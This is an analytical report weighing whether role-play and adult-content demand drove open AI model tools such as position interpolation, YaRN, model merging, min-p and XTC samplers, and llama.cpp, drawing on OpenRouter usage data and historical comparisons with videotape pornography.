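The Independent's *An age-old trade at the cutting edge* claims that pornographers have "unerringly picked winning media" and gives VHS as an example. But pornography also appeared on Betamax, the losing format, so its presence on VHS doesn't show that pornographers picked the winner. People also mostly remember the successes. A fair test would include every format that adult companies adopted and those they ignored.

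The contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD to succeed the DVD came close to such a test because people made predictions in advance. According to Digital Trends, many expected HD DVD to win because adult producers preferred it, but Blu-ray won. Hall recalls that in 2006 Ron Wagner of E! Entertainment credited pornography with the victory of VHS and backed Blu-ray for the same reason. People were using the same theory to predict opposite results. Steve Duplessie, an analyst quoted in Computerwoche before the contest ended, thought the adult industry would supply whatever its customers wanted.

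3D television was a fad despite the release of explicit 3D films. Virtual reality is a weaker counterexample, because Digital Trends only predicted that hardware, price and ease of use would determine which headset succeeded. Pornography may even have held back video on demand. In the 1990s people associated pay-per-view mostly with pornography, and Digital Trends suggests that this led mainstream studios to look for other outlets. Netflix and iTunes later succeeded with large catalogues of ordinary films and no pornography.

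Digital Trends also argues that free, plentiful pornography has weakened the effect, since people can now get it with little trouble or expense. This would help explain why adult content mattered more to early videotape than to Blu-ray. Demand can remain just as strong without leading people to pay extra for a new device.

Many of the early figures come from doubtful sources. Alilunas notes that historians of adult film have few archives and often rely on anecdotes, insiders' memories and the industry itself, and that their accounts frequently lack supporting evidence. Adult companies had an interest in looking like pioneers. The speaker in Computerwoche said they had pushed the technology "more than anyone else". Johnson was arguing against censorship, but its supporters could also use high estimates, such as Rimm's, to show how much pornography there was to restrict.

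Strong claims about adult content's role in spreading new media often come without figures. American Heritage quotes a business reporter who in 1978 called it an open secret that visual sex was the biggest market for camcorders. Sony did not sell a combined camera and recorder until 1983, according to Cusumano and colleagues, so the reporter was probably writing about portable recorders with separate cameras. Brookings' *How sex drives innovation and digital regulation* calls the sex industry a crucial factor in the move from cable television and video to the internet. It gives no figures and opens with the author's memory of finding explicit films on cable in the 1970s.

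Historians may also have underestimated pornography's role. Coopersmith told American Heritage that it often stays hidden because people prefer not to see it. Alilunas found that several histories of home video gave adult films a single paragraph or left them out. Lucas Hilderbrand, who has written a history of videotape, praised Alilunas's *Smutty Little Movies* as the first book to successfully uncover the industrial history of adult video, and observed that writers had long taken adult video's importance for granted. Because the standard story rests on so little research, its figures could be too high or too low.

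### What carries over to downloadable models

Role-play users resemble the first buyers of explicit tapes if they accepted costs and inconvenience that put other people off. They have a similar reason to, since a model running at home offers more privacy than a company's website. If the comparison holds, role-play's share of open-model use should fall as other users arrive, even if the number of role-play users does not. A small share today would therefore not mean that role-play was unimportant at the start.

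Sony's position with Betamax also resembled that of a company that releases an open-weight model but bars erotica from its own service. Neither company can control what other people do with its product. Independent duplication plants took the work that Sony refused, much as other suppliers may serve the users whom the AI company turns away.

Coopersmith (2000) describes how home video and computers blurred the line between the people who made, distributed and watched pornography. Fine-tuning does the same for role-play users, who can contribute labour as well as money, whereas early buyers of explicit tapes could mostly contribute only money.

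Hollywood was slow to release films on tape because it feared copying, and adult companies filled the gap. With open models, by contrast, large companies usually come first, and adult demand can't be decisive for a base model that they would have released anyway. Video shops are probably a better comparison than video recorders, because adult customers helped pay for a way to distribute films for machines that others had developed. Adult demand would likewise have more influence on the websites that distribute modified open models and the programs that run them.

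Earlier media also gave their buyers no means of causing mass harm comparable to what uncensored models might provide. Johnson could describe pornography as a positive good partly because so many of the other uses of these media were welcome. The same video recorder could play an explicit film and tape a football game. Those media did help some criminals, and Brookings lists sex trafficking and the exploitation of children among the abuses of the internet. But a sufficiently capable uncensored model might bring someone closer to making a biological weapon, which cheaper video recorders did not do.

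## How people use open models: usage records and surveys

If downloadable models follow the course of videotape, role-play should account for much of their early use and a shrinking share later. Records from OpenRouter, a company that lets customers send requests to hundreds of AI models through a single account, broadly fit that pattern. Role-play made up about half of open-model use there in 2025, but sexual content probably made up far less.

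### The OpenRouter study

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. A token is a short piece of text, about four characters of English on average. The count includes both what users send and what models write back. The records include the time, model, length and cost of each request but not its text, which the researchers never saw.

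The researchers used labels that OpenRouter had already assigned to identify what people were doing. The company randomly sampled about 0.25 percent of prompts and replies, from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. It ran up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt through a Google service that sorts text by topic, and dropped any label with a confidence score below 0.5. The researchers then grouped Google's topics into broad categories such as programming, translation and role-play. Consistent labels began only in May 2025, so the category figures cover about seven months. Most of these figures also leave out prompts that fitted no category.

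By late 2025, open models handled about a third of all tokens on the platform. Role-play made up about 52 percent of open-model tokens, and programming came second with 15 to 20 percent. Role-play also moved towards open models during the year, as this breakdown of role-play tokens shows. The last figure is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Models handling role-play | May 2025 | Late 2025 |
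|---|---|---|
| Closed models | about 70% | about 42% |
| Open models from outside China | about 22% | about 43% |
| Chinese open models | about 8% | about 15% |

Usage differed widely between developers' models. Role-play, casual chat and other entertainment often accounted for more than two-thirds of the use of models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company with the most open-model traffic. Programming made up 40 to 60 percent of the use of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Programming and technology together accounted for more than 80 percent of the use of Anthropic's closed Claude models, and role-play for a very small share.

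Some of the study's figures seem inconsistent. The text gives the late-2025 split shown above, but the chart's caption describes role-play as roughly evenly divided between Chinese and other open models. Role-play made up only about 33 percent of the tokens of Chinese open models as a group, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's two-thirds unless casual chat explains much of the gap or the figures cover different weeks. If the 33 percent is right, role-play must have made up about 70 percent of the tokens of open models from outside China to produce the overall 52 percent. These problems don't change the broad finding that role-play was the largest use of open models, but they make the exact percentages less certain.

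The study also covers open models in general, few of which are uncensored. The ten developers with the most open-model traffic were all organizations, including Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Google. The eighth, TNG, is a German consultancy that merged several DeepSeek models, and the resulting models handled 1.13 trillion tokens. Merged models can therefore reach a large audience through a business with no obvious roots in role-play, although some of that audience may have been role-players. Someone who role-plays through OpenRouter doesn't need quantization, because the model runs on another company's servers.

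The researchers had a commercial interest in the subject. Most of the main authors worked at OpenRouter, and the others worked at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts OpenRouter's fee at about 5 percent of what customers spend, so the company gains when developers see a busy market with many models worth trying. In its announcement, *State of AI*, a16z recommended the report to people building or investing in AI. The study describes role-play as a substantial opportunity for consumer applications. These interests are a reason to discount the study's claim that OpenRouter is representative of AI use at large, but they don't imply that anyone altered the figures. A company courting business customers might have preferred role-play to be less prominent.

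### How much of the role-play was sexual

It is tempting to read the 52 percent as a measure of demand for erotica. But the study also broke down role-play by topic, across open and closed models together. Nearly 60 percent of role-play tokens carried the label for role-playing games, 15.6 percent the label for writers' resources and 15.4 percent the label for adult content. If role-play on open models had the same mix, then the adult share of all open-model tokens was

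0.154 × 0.52 ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent.

Open models may well have handled more than their share of adult role-play, since several closed services restrict it. Assuming that closed models handled none gives an upper limit. In late 2025 open models handled about 58 percent of role-play tokens, so the adult label would have covered 0.154 ÷ 0.58, or about 27 percent, of their role-play and about 14 percent of all their tokens. With the May split, when open models handled only 30 percent of role-play, it would have covered about 27 percent of all their tokens. The true limit lies between 14 and 27 percent, because the 15.4 percent adult share of role-play covers the whole period. Even 27 percent is only about half of the 52 percent of open-model tokens that went to role-play.

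These calculations depend on accurate labels, and there are several reasons to think the labels missed sexual content. A role-play prompt usually describes the character and setting before the conversation begins. The classifier reads about 6 percent of a 4,000-token prompt, which is roughly 16,000 characters long. A story that opens in a tavern and later turns explicit can therefore keep its role-playing-game label. People who write sexual material may also be less willing to share their data, even for a discount.

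Another problem is that the PDF version of the study places Google's adult topic inside role-play, while the web version by Aubakirova and colleagues lists it as a separate category. Both versions report the same 15.4 percent within role-play. If some adult prompts were counted in the separate category, the 8 percent estimate leaves them out. It also leaves out any erotica that the classifier labeled as literature.

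The study could also overstate adult use. A role-play program may begin every conversation with instructions that permit explicit scenes, which could lead the classifier to label a sword fight as adult. Cost-conscious role-play users may also have been especially likely to accept the discount, which would give them too much weight in the sample. I suspect the missed content outweighs the false alarms, but the study has no hand-checked sample of conversations to confirm this.

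The adult label also does not match the restricted uses in the claim. It could cover both lawful erotica about adults and unlawful material. It could miss a violent or cruel scene that a commercial model would refuse, and include a discussion of sex that the same model would allow. Closed models still handled 42 percent of role-play in late 2025, so they evidently allow plenty of it.

### Tokens, people and prices

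A count of tokens is not a count of people. OpenRouter warns that none of its public rankings measures users or spending. Chat programs typically resend the earlier conversation with every new message, so long conversations pile up tokens quickly. Take a role-play of 20 exchanges that each add 200 tokens. The finished conversation contains 4,000 tokens, but the model has processed

200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 42,000

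tokens along the way. Someone who asks 20 unrelated questions of the same length uses only 4,000. A fairly small number of devoted role-players could therefore produce a large share of the traffic. Programming has the same property, since requests about code often exceed 20,000 tokens each.

Price also matters in long conversations. After discounts for repeated text, customers paid an average of $1.94 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.39 for one of DeepSeek's V3 models, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. Ten of these role-plays a day for a month would cost about $24 with Claude and $5 with DeepSeek. Role-play as a whole fell at or below the median cost of the study's categories. A hobbyist could easily prefer an open model because of price alone, even if no model had ever refused their requests.

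Across all models in the study, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. But that comparison combines businesses that will pay for reliability with hobbyists, whom the researchers describe as very sensitive to cost. It also compares different models at different prices, so it does not show how role-play users would respond if one model became cheaper.

Closed models' share of role-play fell in the months after May 2025, but restrictions that were already in place that month cannot by themselves explain the change. New open models are a more obvious cause, although they may have attracted people whom the restrictions had long frustrated. The researchers suggest that open models lead in role-play because they can be uncensored or are easier to customize, but their records contain no information about users' motives.

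Models can lose share while their use grows, so a falling share doesn't show that users left. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* estimates that closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 64 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026. Over the same period, their weekly use grew nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. Closed models could likewise have gained role-play users in 2025 while open models gained more.

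### Models that run at home

OpenRouter's records don't cover models that people run on their own computers, where the claim about uncensored models matters most. On OpenRouter, models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share during 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues caution that people most often run models of this size themselves, so total use of these models may have grown. 10a Labs found that many uncensored models on Hugging Face fall well within this range, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

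The adult share of use could be higher or lower among home users than among OpenRouter's customers. People who want privacy for sexual fiction have a good reason to keep it off any company's servers, which would raise the share at home. But the same privacy appeals to lawyers with confidential files and programmers whose employers forbid outside services, which would lower it. Download counts can't settle the question because they don't show how often, if ever, each copy is used.

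### The growth of coding and agents in 2026

In the year after the study, OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, according to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Most of the new traffic came from agents, programs that call a model many times to complete a task. Access keys that OpenRouter classes as agentic accounted for 19 percent of tokens in December 2025 and 79 percent in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that their share was 76 percent in October 2026, up from 8 percent a year earlier.

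These figures make it almost certain that role-play's share of open-model use has fallen. Open models handled 48.4 percent of tokens in the week of 13 April 2026, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). Suppose that their share was no lower in November and that agentic keys carried no role-play. Role-play could then have made up at most 21 percent of all tokens. Even if every one of those tokens had gone to an open model, role-play would have been no more than

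0.21 ÷ 0.484 ≈ 0.43

or 43 percent of open-model use, compared with 52 percent in 2025. The real figure is probably far lower, since people also use open models for ordinary questions, translation and much else.

Coding accounts for much of the rest. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that programming makes up half of OpenRouter's classified tokens and technology a fifth. That leaves about 30 percent for ten other uses, including role-play. This does not by itself prove that role-play's share has declined, because the 2025 figures imply that it was then about 30 percent of tokens across open and closed models. Direct comparison is also getting harder because OpenRouter's newer scheme, described in *Task classification market share*, sorts tasks into code, data, agent and general, with no top-level heading for role-play.

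OpenRouter's lists of the busiest applications also show this change. Janitor AI, a site for chatting with invented characters, came first in an edition of *AI Model Rankings* from around January 2026, ahead of every coding tool. It had dropped to fifth by about March, in *App & Agent Rankings*. The table adds up the tokens for five role-play applications that appear in both lists and in OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings* from around May.

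| | About January 2026 | About March 2026 | About May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the five role-play applications | 77 billion | 53 billion | 54 billion |
| Tokens of the 20 busiest applications | 269 billion | 1,141 billion | not listed |
| Share of the five | 29% | 5% | not listed |

The five applications lost some traffic, but their share fell mainly because traffic to other applications grew. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, accounted for 59 percent of the March total. Without it, the five applications' share would still have fallen to about 11 percent. The lists seem to cover one day each, so an unusual day could explain part of the change. They also include only applications that agree to appear. ISEKAI ZERO, a newer adventure-game service, accounted for 28 billion tokens in March. If that traffic counts as role-play, the volume of role-play hardly changed.

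The volume of role-play stayed fairly steady while its share became much smaller, as happened with adult videotapes. The OpenRouter category data begin too late to show role-play's share in 2023 or 2024, when hobbyists were building many of the early tools.

OpenRouter still seeks role-play customers. Its page *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* explains how to connect its models to Janitor AI and to SillyTavern, a chat program for enthusiasts. The page ranks models by their total traffic, including coding, so the ranking does not measure what role-players prefer.

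Role-play's share of spending on OpenRouter may be smaller than its share of tokens. In April 2026 open models handled 48.4 percent of tokens but brought in only 15.3 percent of the money, so the average closed-model token cost about five times as much as the average open-model token. Role-play tends to be cheap even by OpenRouter's standards, so a large volume of it may not bring much money to anyone building tools.

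### What people want from fewer refusals

Studies of ChatGPT suggest that OpenRouter's customers are unusual. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, put writing fiction at 1.4 percent of use, creative ideas at 3.9 percent and self-expression, which includes role-play, at 4.3 percent. Even if all three categories were entirely role-play, they would make up less than 10 percent of use. The paper counts messages instead of tokens, which makes long conversations look smaller. ChatGPT also limited erotica, so a low figure could reflect weak demand, refusals that ended conversations early, or users who had gone elsewhere.

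Unlike OpenRouter's records, public collections of conversations let researchers read the text and judge for themselves what is sexual. WildChat, for example, contains a million conversations with ChatGPT. But ChatGPT is a closed model, and people who agree to publish their chats may behave differently from people who run a model at home so that nobody can see theirs. Such a collection can help show that people ask a commercial service for sexual material, but not what they do after a refusal.

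Motives are even harder to recover from logs, and one person may have several. A novelist might choose an open model because it is cheap, stay because it writes convincing villains, and later discover that it will also write sex scenes. If asked why they use the model, they could give any of these reasons. People recruited from a role-play forum would probably mention refusals and sexual content more often, while programmers would more often mention cost and confidentiality. The most useful answers for testing the claim would come from people who had built or paid for a tool, and would cover what they used before and why they stopped using it.

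Many people want fewer refusals for reasons unrelated to sex. A crime writer may want a model to write a convincing poisoner, and a game designer may want one to play a torturer without breaking character. Anthropic's verification programme may be enough for some security testers, but a tester who can't send a client's data to an outside company may still want a model that runs locally.

Political censorship is another reason to modify open models. Chinese developers' models often avoid subjects sensitive in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model retrained to answer questions about these subjects. Perplexity had the money and skill to do this without help from role-play users, and its customers would have wanted the model even if every commercial service had allowed erotica.

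## Tools that came out of role-play and adult communities: case histories

Perplexity publicly announced why it retrained R1. Hobbyists often document their work too, explaining what they are making, arguing about it with other users and crediting the people whose work they borrowed. These records often show who built a tool, why, and who uses it now. Judging whether adult demand was pivotal also requires looking at what other people were building at the time.

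### SuperHOT and longer memory

In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev was working on SuperHOT, an adapter for writing fiction with a sexual focus using Meta's LLaMA model. SuperHOT needed a longer context window than LLaMA had. A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and LLaMA's was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. By the third or fourth scene of a story, the opening no longer fit in the window, so the model could not use any names or promises from it.

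Training the model on longer passages was the obvious remedy, but it kept failing. In one attempt, kaiokendev trained an adapter on about 1,000 samples, roughly half of them 3,072 tokens long, and had the model continue a story. The continuation began with a sunset, then turned into what read like abstracts from education journals, and ended in strings of numbers.

The trouble lay in how LLaMA keeps track of word order. It represents each token partly by pairs of numbers that work like the hands of a clock. For the token at position m, each hand turns by an angle of

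m × θ

where θ is the speed of that particular hand. The fastest hand completes a turn in about six tokens, and the slowest takes more than 50,000. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles counts, and this depends on the distance between them. In principle, the scheme should work for a text of any length. In practice, it breaks down soon after the text exceeds the length used in training.

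A talk by Ofir Press, a researcher who had studied this problem, led kaiokendev to suspect that LLaMA had memorized the positions in its training texts and had never learned to judge distance. As a test, kaiokendev restarted the numbering from zero after 2,048, and the model stayed coherent well past 3,000 tokens. Giving several neighbouring tokens the same number worked even better. The final version was a single line of code that multiplied every position by a quarter. In general terms, position m becomes

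m/s, where s = 8,192/2,048 = 4

Dividing each position by four turns 2,048 into 512 and 8,192 into 2,048, so every token in a text four times as long still has a position within the range LLaMA saw in training. Most of the new positions are fractions, such as 512.25, but LLaMA encodes positions as rotations, which can be fractions of a step. After some training with the tighter spacing, SuperHOT stayed coherent to about 7,000 tokens, more than three times the original limit.

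Four researchers at Meta published the same formula that month in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023). They wanted longer windows for long conversations, summaries of long documents and long-term planning. They heard about kaiokendev's post just before they released their paper and described it as concurrent work. By 27 June kaiokendev had heard about the paper and was recommending it for its more extensive experiments. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, credits both kaiokendev and the Meta researchers with the method.

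Meta tested the method much more extensively than a hobbyist could. Chen and colleagues extended the context windows of LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, some of them to 32,768 tokens, with about 1,000 steps of further training. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the next token badly. On a test set of books, the smallest model's perplexity was 7.20 for texts of 2,048 tokens but more than 1,000 for texts twice as long. With squeezed positions, it was 6.95 at 8,192 tokens. Without squeezing, training on more than 10,000 batches of long texts raised the usable window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. Chen and colleagues attributed the method's stability to the scores a model computes when it compares tokens. These scores can go badly wrong at positions beyond the range seen in training, but their upper bound is about 600 times smaller at positions between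 familiar ones.

Chen and colleagues retrained all of each model's weights, using at least 32 high-end graphics processors. Hobbyists on Reddit and GitHub found that training an adapter also seemed to work, which let people with far less hardware use the method.

Demand for sexual fiction thus gave home users a longer context window perhaps a few days early, so it wasn't pivotal. The fix also helps with other long fiction, such as a detective story that relies on a clue from its first chapter. Commercial services were lengthening their windows as well. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, lists a 32,000-token version of GPT-4 from 13 June 2023 and estimates that the longest windows have grown about thirtyfold a year since then. kaiokendev chose a factor of four because OpenAI kept raising its own limits by that factor.

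### From forum posts to commercial models

Squeezing every position equally makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. Similarly, if all the hands of a clock ran four times more slowly, the hour hand could cover a longer period, but two moments a second apart would be hard to distinguish. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) found in *YaRN* that the context windows of earlier models could stretch only about eightfold before the output got worse.

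Two people who co-wrote the paper had already worked on this problem in public, under the names bloc97 and emozilla. On Reddit, bloc97 proposed slowing the fast-rotating parts of a model's position encoding less than the slow-rotating parts. Emozilla proposed adjusting how much positions are compressed as a text grows, so that short texts keep their original positions. The guide *LLM Context Length Extension* quotes the start of emozilla's post, which refers back to kaiokendev's. KoboldCpp, a program for running models at home, soon adopted the newer approach. One user tested it by giving a model the password "six pancakes", followed by 5,900 tokens of filler, and reported that it worked.

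YaRN combines a refined version of these ideas with a small adjustment to how sharply the model concentrates on particular tokens. The refined version gives each hand a new speed:

new speed = (1 − γ) × θ/s + γ × θ

A hand that makes more than 32 turns within the original window has a γ of 1 and keeps its speed. A hand that makes less than one turn has a γ of 0 and slows by the full factor s. Between those limits, γ rises linearly with the number of turns. In LLaMA's window of 2,048 tokens, a hand that turns once every 20 tokens makes about 102 turns and keeps its speed, while one that turns once every 10,000 tokens makes about a fifth of a turn and slows fully. Peng and colleagues report that YaRN needs 10 times less training text and 2.5 times fewer steps than earlier methods. They extended the window of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, to about 128,000 tokens in 600 steps.

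Large developers took up this work quickly. According to Peng and colleagues, Meta's programming model Code Llama used bloc97's approach and Alibaba's Qwen 7B used emozilla's. DeepSeek used YaRN to extend its V3 model from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 128,000, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). YaRN is still in use. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extending a model from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens with it, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes doubling a window of 128,000. For Gemma 3, Google instead used a process similar to the one in Meta's paper, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

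A lawyer who gives DeepSeek-V3 a long contract is therefore using a method whose history includes a model for sexual fiction. This is a clear case of spillover, but it doesn't show that YaRN depended on SuperHOT, because Peng and colleagues credit kaiokendev and Meta alike and broadly follow Meta's procedure for training and testing. A post on a forum they already read may have led bloc97 and emozilla to start sooner, but without SuperHOT they could have started from Meta's paper a few days later.

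### Merging

Merging has a much longer academic history. Lambert and Morrison (2024), writing in the newsletter Interconnects, trace weight averaging to a 1988 paper, which predates the 1990s research Wolfe mentions. They date the modern revival to 2018, when researchers averaged a model's weights from several points in a training run and got a model that performed better on new data. Other researchers then averaged the weights of separately fine-tuned models, and one of the resulting models set a record on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

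Merging spread among hobbyists through image models. By September 2022, users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights, were combining versions of it to get the styles they wanted. Lambert and Morrison call anime models the largest use case and found groups on Hugging Face devoted to "waifu and husbando research", meaning models of favourite anime characters. Looking further, they quickly went from finding toy projects to finding pornographic models. They judged most of what they found unsavoury but not directly malicious, and warned that the same tools could produce abusive images of famous people.

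Demand for adult uses was an early and popular reason to merge models, but merging did not depend on it, because someone with two suitable models can combine them in a few clicks, without the expensive hardware that training requires. Lambert and Morrison quote a Reddit user who thought that people merged models because it was easy, and that 90 percent of the results had become impossible to tell apart.

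People also began merging language models. MythoMax, a popular role-play model from 2023, combined Hermes, Chronos, Airoboros and Huginn. Some of these were built for fiction, but Hermes was a general assistant, so role-players also benefited from other people's work. Other merges had nothing to do with role-play. One hobbyist made a 22-billion-parameter model because Meta had not released the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. NeuralBeagle14-7B combined 14 sets of weights, and Lambert and Morrison considered it a breakthrough for a model of its size.

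Academic researchers were improving model merging at the same time. TIES-Merging, from June 2023, addresses cases where fine-tuned models change the same weight in opposite directions. It discards the smallest changes, selects an increase or a decrease for each weight, and combines only the changes in that direction. The researchers tested it on T5, a Google language model, and had no apparent interest in characters or stories.

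So there is only a weak case that the merging method depended on adult demand, and a somewhat better one that its popularity did. Anime fans and role-players ran a huge number of informal trials. They may also have been many of the early users of Mergekit, which Lambert and Morrison call the most popular merging program. Early messages from its developer and first testers would help settle whether the developer wrote it partly for role-play.

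### Samplers written for fiction

The model gives every possible next token a probability, and a part of the program called the sampler picks one. Raising a setting called temperature flattens the probabilities, which makes the text more varied but also produces more nonsense. The usual safeguard, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 90 percent, and discards the rest.

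Andrew Baker thought of an alternative, min-p, and shared it with hobbyists before co-writing a paper about it. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, say it began as a passion project to find out whether small open models could write diverse and interesting stories. Min-p discards every token whose probability is below

base threshold × probability of the most likely token

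With a base threshold of 0.1, the cut-off is 9.5 percent when the top token has a probability of 95 percent, and 0.6 percent when it has a probability of 6 percent. The sampler therefore keeps few tokens when one is very likely and more when many continuations are plausible. One of the paper's example sentences describes a rainbow as the result of the dispersion of something. At a very high temperature, top-p still allows "water" and "a" as the next word, while min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight". Nguyen and colleagues explain the benefit with fantasy role-play, where a user wants many options when naming a character and accuracy when the name comes up again.

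Early users tried min-p in KoboldCpp and SillyTavern, and at least one was using it to write stories. *samplers : Min-P sampler implementation*, by kalomaze, Gerganov and cebtenzzre, soon added it to llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers, and switched it on by default. Hugging Face's main software library now includes it, as do vLLM and SGLang, which companies use to serve models to many customers at once.

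Whether min-p improves anything is much less clear. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined all the evidence in the original min-p paper. People had scored stories from three samplers, but the original paper left out one sampler's scores, a third of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 comparisons on the full scores for the settings that produced the most varied text. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after correcting for the number of tests. They also tested nine models on school mathematics problems, using about 6,000 hours of processor time, and found no consistent advantage for min-p when each sampler had the same amount of tuning.

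Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study and still maintain that min-p is better. Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p won in this study only at settings where it scored lower than it did at other settings. The first paper's adoption figures, 49,000 GitHub repositories and 1.1 million stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), proved unsubstantiated, and Nguyen and colleagues withdrew them. Their revised paper gives 667,000 stars for the software packages that include min-p, which counts everyone who starred those packages, whether or not they have used min-p.

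Min-p shows that an idea from hobbyist fiction can become a standard feature of general software. But if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, other users gained little from it. The idea was also not entirely new, since Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a 2023 method from academic researchers used a very similar threshold as one part of a more complicated procedure. Nguyen and colleagues do not mention sexual content as a motive.

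A later sampler is more closely linked to role-play. In August 2024, p-e-w's *Exclude Top Choices (XTC)* proposed adding it to a popular interface for running models at home. XTC sometimes removes the most likely tokens instead of the least likely ones. Suppose a story has reached the words "shivers down her", and the model gives "spine" a probability of 71 percent and "back" 12 percent. With a threshold of 10 percent, XTC removes "spine" and keeps "back", which makes the phrase slightly less clichéd. It does this at random, half the time at the recommended setting. If only one token passes the threshold, XTC keeps it, so it doesn't remove the answer to a simple sum.

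Most of p-e-w's practical testing was in adventure-style role-play chats. The next day another user shared a patch that made XTC work with SillyTavern. A tester with a larger model found the writing far more creative but the model "much dumber"; for example, characters got out of a car and then drove off. The interface's developer had already tried a cruder version of the idea, and accepted p-e-w's in September. By March 2026, llama-cpp-d's *SamplerChain.minP* (2026), a documentation page for programmers who use llama.cpp, listed XTC and min-p among the standard options.

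XTC would probably not exist without people who wanted livelier fiction. But it is of little use to anyone who wants help with something dangerous, because a less likely word in technical instructions is often a wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues mention that high temperatures might help people get around guardrails, though they knew of no instances.

### Chat programs, llama.cpp and volunteer quantizers

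Role-players had more influence on the programs people type into than on the software that runs the models. In 2021, hobbyists released KoboldAI, a program for writing stories with a model. It could import adventures from AI Dungeon, a commercial text game. SillyTavern began in early 2023 as an offshoot of TavernAI, a hobbyist program for chatting with invented characters. SillyTavern users write and share character descriptions, and connect the program to a model running at home or on a company's servers.

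Neither program would have had much purpose without people who wanted interactive fiction. The share of them who wanted sexual fiction is at least as unclear as the share among OpenRouter's customers. SillyTavern also works with commercial models, so some of its users never use an open one.

llama.cpp, by contrast, was a general tool that role-players adopted. Georgi Gerganov wrote it in March 2023 to run LLaMA on a MacBook, with the weights quantized to 4 bits. It used a library that he had already built and applied to speech recognition. KoboldCpp then combined llama.cpp with KoboldAI's interface. Ollama and LM Studio also used llama.cpp.

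Role-players and fiction writers helped improve llama.cpp for everyone through samplers and testing. Chen and colleagues cite a discussion on the project's own page in which users took up kaiokendev's method. But llama.cpp existed before these contributions and had many other users.

The best argument that adult demand mattered here is the timing. KoboldAI let people run language models at home about two years before llama.cpp, when those models were too weak for most office work but could already write an entertaining story. Its users were in a similar position to the first customers of video shops. They already had experience downloading models and fitting them onto home computers, so they may have been a ready audience for LLaMA. Even so, llama.cpp ran one of the year's most talked-about models on a laptop, and it would have found users without them.

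Quantization had support outside role-play and adult communities from the start. Academic researchers published GPTQ, a method for compressing large language models to 3 or 4 bits per weight, in October 2022. Companies also have reason to compress models, since smaller ones cost less to run in a data centre. The *A.X K2 Technical Report*, for example, reports that serving the model at 4 bits did not harm its ability to find information in long texts in tests.

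Volunteers made quantized models easy to find. TheBloke, the best known in 2023, published thousands of converted models, partly funded by donations. These included MythoMax, but also programming models and general assistants. Volunteers who convert whatever is popular will convert more role-play models when demand for them rises, and an enthusiast with an old graphics card may download only those. Without role-players, volunteers would have had a smaller audience but still plenty of models to convert. Model makers would have done some of the conversion themselves, as later happened with Qwen3.5.

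### Where adult demand mattered most

The tools that depended most on role-play, such as SillyTavern, tend to be the least useful to people who don't role-play. Long context windows, quantization and llama.cpp are useful to almost everyone, so people outside role-play communities were building them too.

The developers of these tools formed a loose community. When p-e-w proposed XTC, LostRuins, who develops KoboldCpp, was among the first to question the design and soon offered to try it out. Such contact helps explain how quickly an idea can spread from one program to another. However, it is weak evidence about the removal of guardrails, because samplers and chat programs do not change a model's weights.

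The table shows how strong the case is that adult demand was pivotal for each tool. The last column notes where the evidence concerns role-play or fiction in general.

| Tool | First purpose | Independent origin | Case that adult demand was pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | Longer memory for a model that wrote sexual fiction | Meta published the same method in the same month | Very weak: a delay of days |
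| YaRN | Longer context windows for open models in general | Meta's paper offered another starting point | Weak |
| Merging | Models that cope better with new data | Academic work from 1988 onwards | Weak for the method, moderate for its early popularity |
| Min-p | More varied stories from small models | A similar threshold in an academic method | Weak: the stated motive was fiction, not erotica |
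| XTC | Less repetitive fiction and role-play | A cruder attempt by another hobbyist | Moderate for role-play, unclear for adult content |
| KoboldAI | Writing stories and playing text adventures | AI Dungeon offered similar play as a commercial service | Strong for interactive fiction, moderate for adult content |
| SillyTavern | Chatting with invented characters | TavernAI, which served the same users | Strong for role-play, moderate for adult content |
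| llama.cpp | Running LLaMA on a MacBook | Began as a general tool | Very weak |
| Community quantization | Fitting models onto home computers | Academic methods and companies' own compressed models | Weak: role-play added to an existing demand |

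## Who pays: revenue, commissions, donations and grants

SuperHOT, min-p and XTC are free. But companies also charge for role-play, and some of that money could reach the people who modify open models and write software for them. The companies disclose a fair amount about what users spend but much less about what toolmakers receive.

### What users spend

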